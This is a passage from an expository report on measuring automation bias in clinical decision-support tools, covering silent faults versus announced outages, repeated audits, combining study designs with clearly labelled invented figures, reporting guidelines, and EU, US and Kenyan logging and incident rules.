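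The main bias is that participants know no patient is at risk. Researchers have to hide the planted errors at first, so they should explain them afterwards, particularly if a clinician might otherwise remember a wrong drug dose and use it.

### Outages and faulty updates

Software sometimes fails in ways researchers did not plan. In the randomised trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it, affecting 45 consultations. In the first month of the 2025 study, heavy use slowed the tool so much that its advice often arrived too late.

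Failures like these are most useful to researchers when some are announced and others are silent. Doctors know that no warning will appear during an announced outage, but during a silent fault they may still take the lack of a warning to mean that a prescription is safe. By comparing the two, researchers can determine how many omission errors come from relying on the software.

Suppose an update accidentally removes the fluconazole-warfarin warning for six weeks, and the whole system is also down on several announced days that year. The table gives invented results for patients on warfarin who have a fungal infection.

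| State of the software | Dangerous prescriptions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Warning works | 10 |
| Announced outage | 40 |
| Silent fault | 70 |

When the warning works, it prevents 30 dangerous prescriptions per 1,000 patients. During the silent fault, doctors write 30 more per 1,000 than when they know the software is off. This difference is an estimate of the net number of new omission errors.

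The estimate could be too high if doctors are unusually careful during an announced outage. Outages may also happen at busy times, when doctors make more mistakes for other reasons. A single hospital would probably have too few patients with this combination, so several hospitals with the same software would need to pool their records.

No one may prolong a software fault to study it. Once staff discover that a drug-interaction warning is missing, they have to restore it and find the patients who received both drugs. Researchers can prepare to study such faults by keeping a dated record of every software version, rule change and outage. Without that record, they may never learn when a fault began if no one noticed it at the time.

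### Measuring again over several years

These studies each cover one period, but clinicians' reliance and skill may change as they use a system. Researchers could repeat the audit every six months and keep asking clinicians for early decisions in a small random share of cases. The audits would show whether the software's error rate changes. The early decisions would show whether clinicians get worse at working alone or more likely to abandon a right answer.

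The 2025 study recorded one such change over 11 weeks. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger an alert, without necessarily treating patients better. Expert review of the early notes could help distinguish these explanations.

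Over several years, software updates, new guidelines and staff changes would also affect the results. A study should therefore follow the same clinicians where possible, test some of them on a fixed set of old cases, and compare them with colleagues who started using the tool later. The main ethical risk is that managers could use the results to rank or discipline clinicians. Clinicians may then enter an early decision that they expect the software to agree with, and the study would no longer measure their own judgement.

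### Putting the results together

Estimating every term in the frequency formulas requires combining several study designs. The next table shows how, with invented figures for a prescribing system that clinicians use 100,000 times a year.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Software logs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong advice, or real problems missed by the software | Audit, with independent tests where possible | 4,000 | 1,000 |
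| Cases the clinician would have got right unaided | Early decisions or delayed advice | 2,400 | 500 |
| New errors | Early decisions for commissions, silent faults for omissions | 600 | 200 |

In this example, the system causes eight new errors per 1,000 uses. The 600 commission errors amount to 15 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. A study that withholds advice at random should find a net increase of 15 errors per 100 or slightly less, because it subtracts any errors that clinicians corrected. If it finds 25, the early decisions have probably made clinicians more cautious than usual.

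All the figures should come from the same software and similar patients. For example, a switching rate from radiologists reading mammograms can't be applied to doctors writing prescriptions. It is also better to calculate the results for easy and hard cases separately and then add them, because the software may be wrong more often on cases that clinicians also find hard.

To estimate severity, experts would grade a random sample of the new errors for the harm each could have caused and the harm it did cause. Suppose they grade 100 of the 800 errors and find one severe case. That suggests eight severe errors a year, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 44.

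Researchers can improve this estimate by also reviewing every death, emergency admission and serious drug injury among the system's patients, and checking the logs for wrong or missing advice. Penda did this on a small scale when it compared its 12 safety reports with the tool's visible and hidden alerts. Working backwards from harm finds more of the rare severe cases than a random sample does, but it misses errors that did no harm, so it can't replace the sample.

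### What every study should report

A study of decision support would be much easier to use in such a calculation if it reported at least the following:

- the number of times clinicians used the system, including cases in which it gave no alert
- how often the advice was wrong, who judged it and how well the judges agreed
- the numbers of new, corrected, persistent and retained answers
- commission and omission errors separately
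- the number of new errors in each class of harm, with potential harm separate from harm that occurred

A study that compares separate groups can't supply the third item, so it should report the errors in each group after right advice and after wrong advice. Readers can then calculate the smallest and largest possible number of new errors.

Current guidelines cover some of this. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI and reported both the quality of red alerts and how often clinicians followed them, but a trial can comply with CONSORT-AI without counting new errors.

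DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, comes closer. It asks researchers to report errors by the system and its users, how often users agreed with the system, and whether they changed their minds because of it. To show new errors, researchers would also have to report whether each change was from right to wrong or wrong to right.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

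The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including much medical software, to log events automatically. Providers and users will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. When they do, the logs should make audits easier, but six months is too short for a study that follows clinicians for years. The Act also doesn't require clinicians to record a decision before seeing the system's advice.

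In the United States, health data security rules require hospitals to have ways of recording activity in their electronic systems. These rules are meant to protect the data, so a hospital could comply without storing the text of each recommendation.

The EU and the US require medical device manufacturers to report serious incidents, and US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. The EU's definition of an incident includes user errors caused by a product's design, which could cover some cases of automation bias. But like other incident reports, these reports depend on someone noticing the software's role, and they can't establish how often automation bias causes errors.

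Some decision support is exempt from US device rules. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. Because the exemption depends on intended use, it does not establish how clinicians actually use the software, which is what matters for automation bias.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In their audit of the tool, Agweyu and colleagues argue that monitoring after installation should be standard practice, but they doubt that developers and clinics will do the extra work unless regulators require it.
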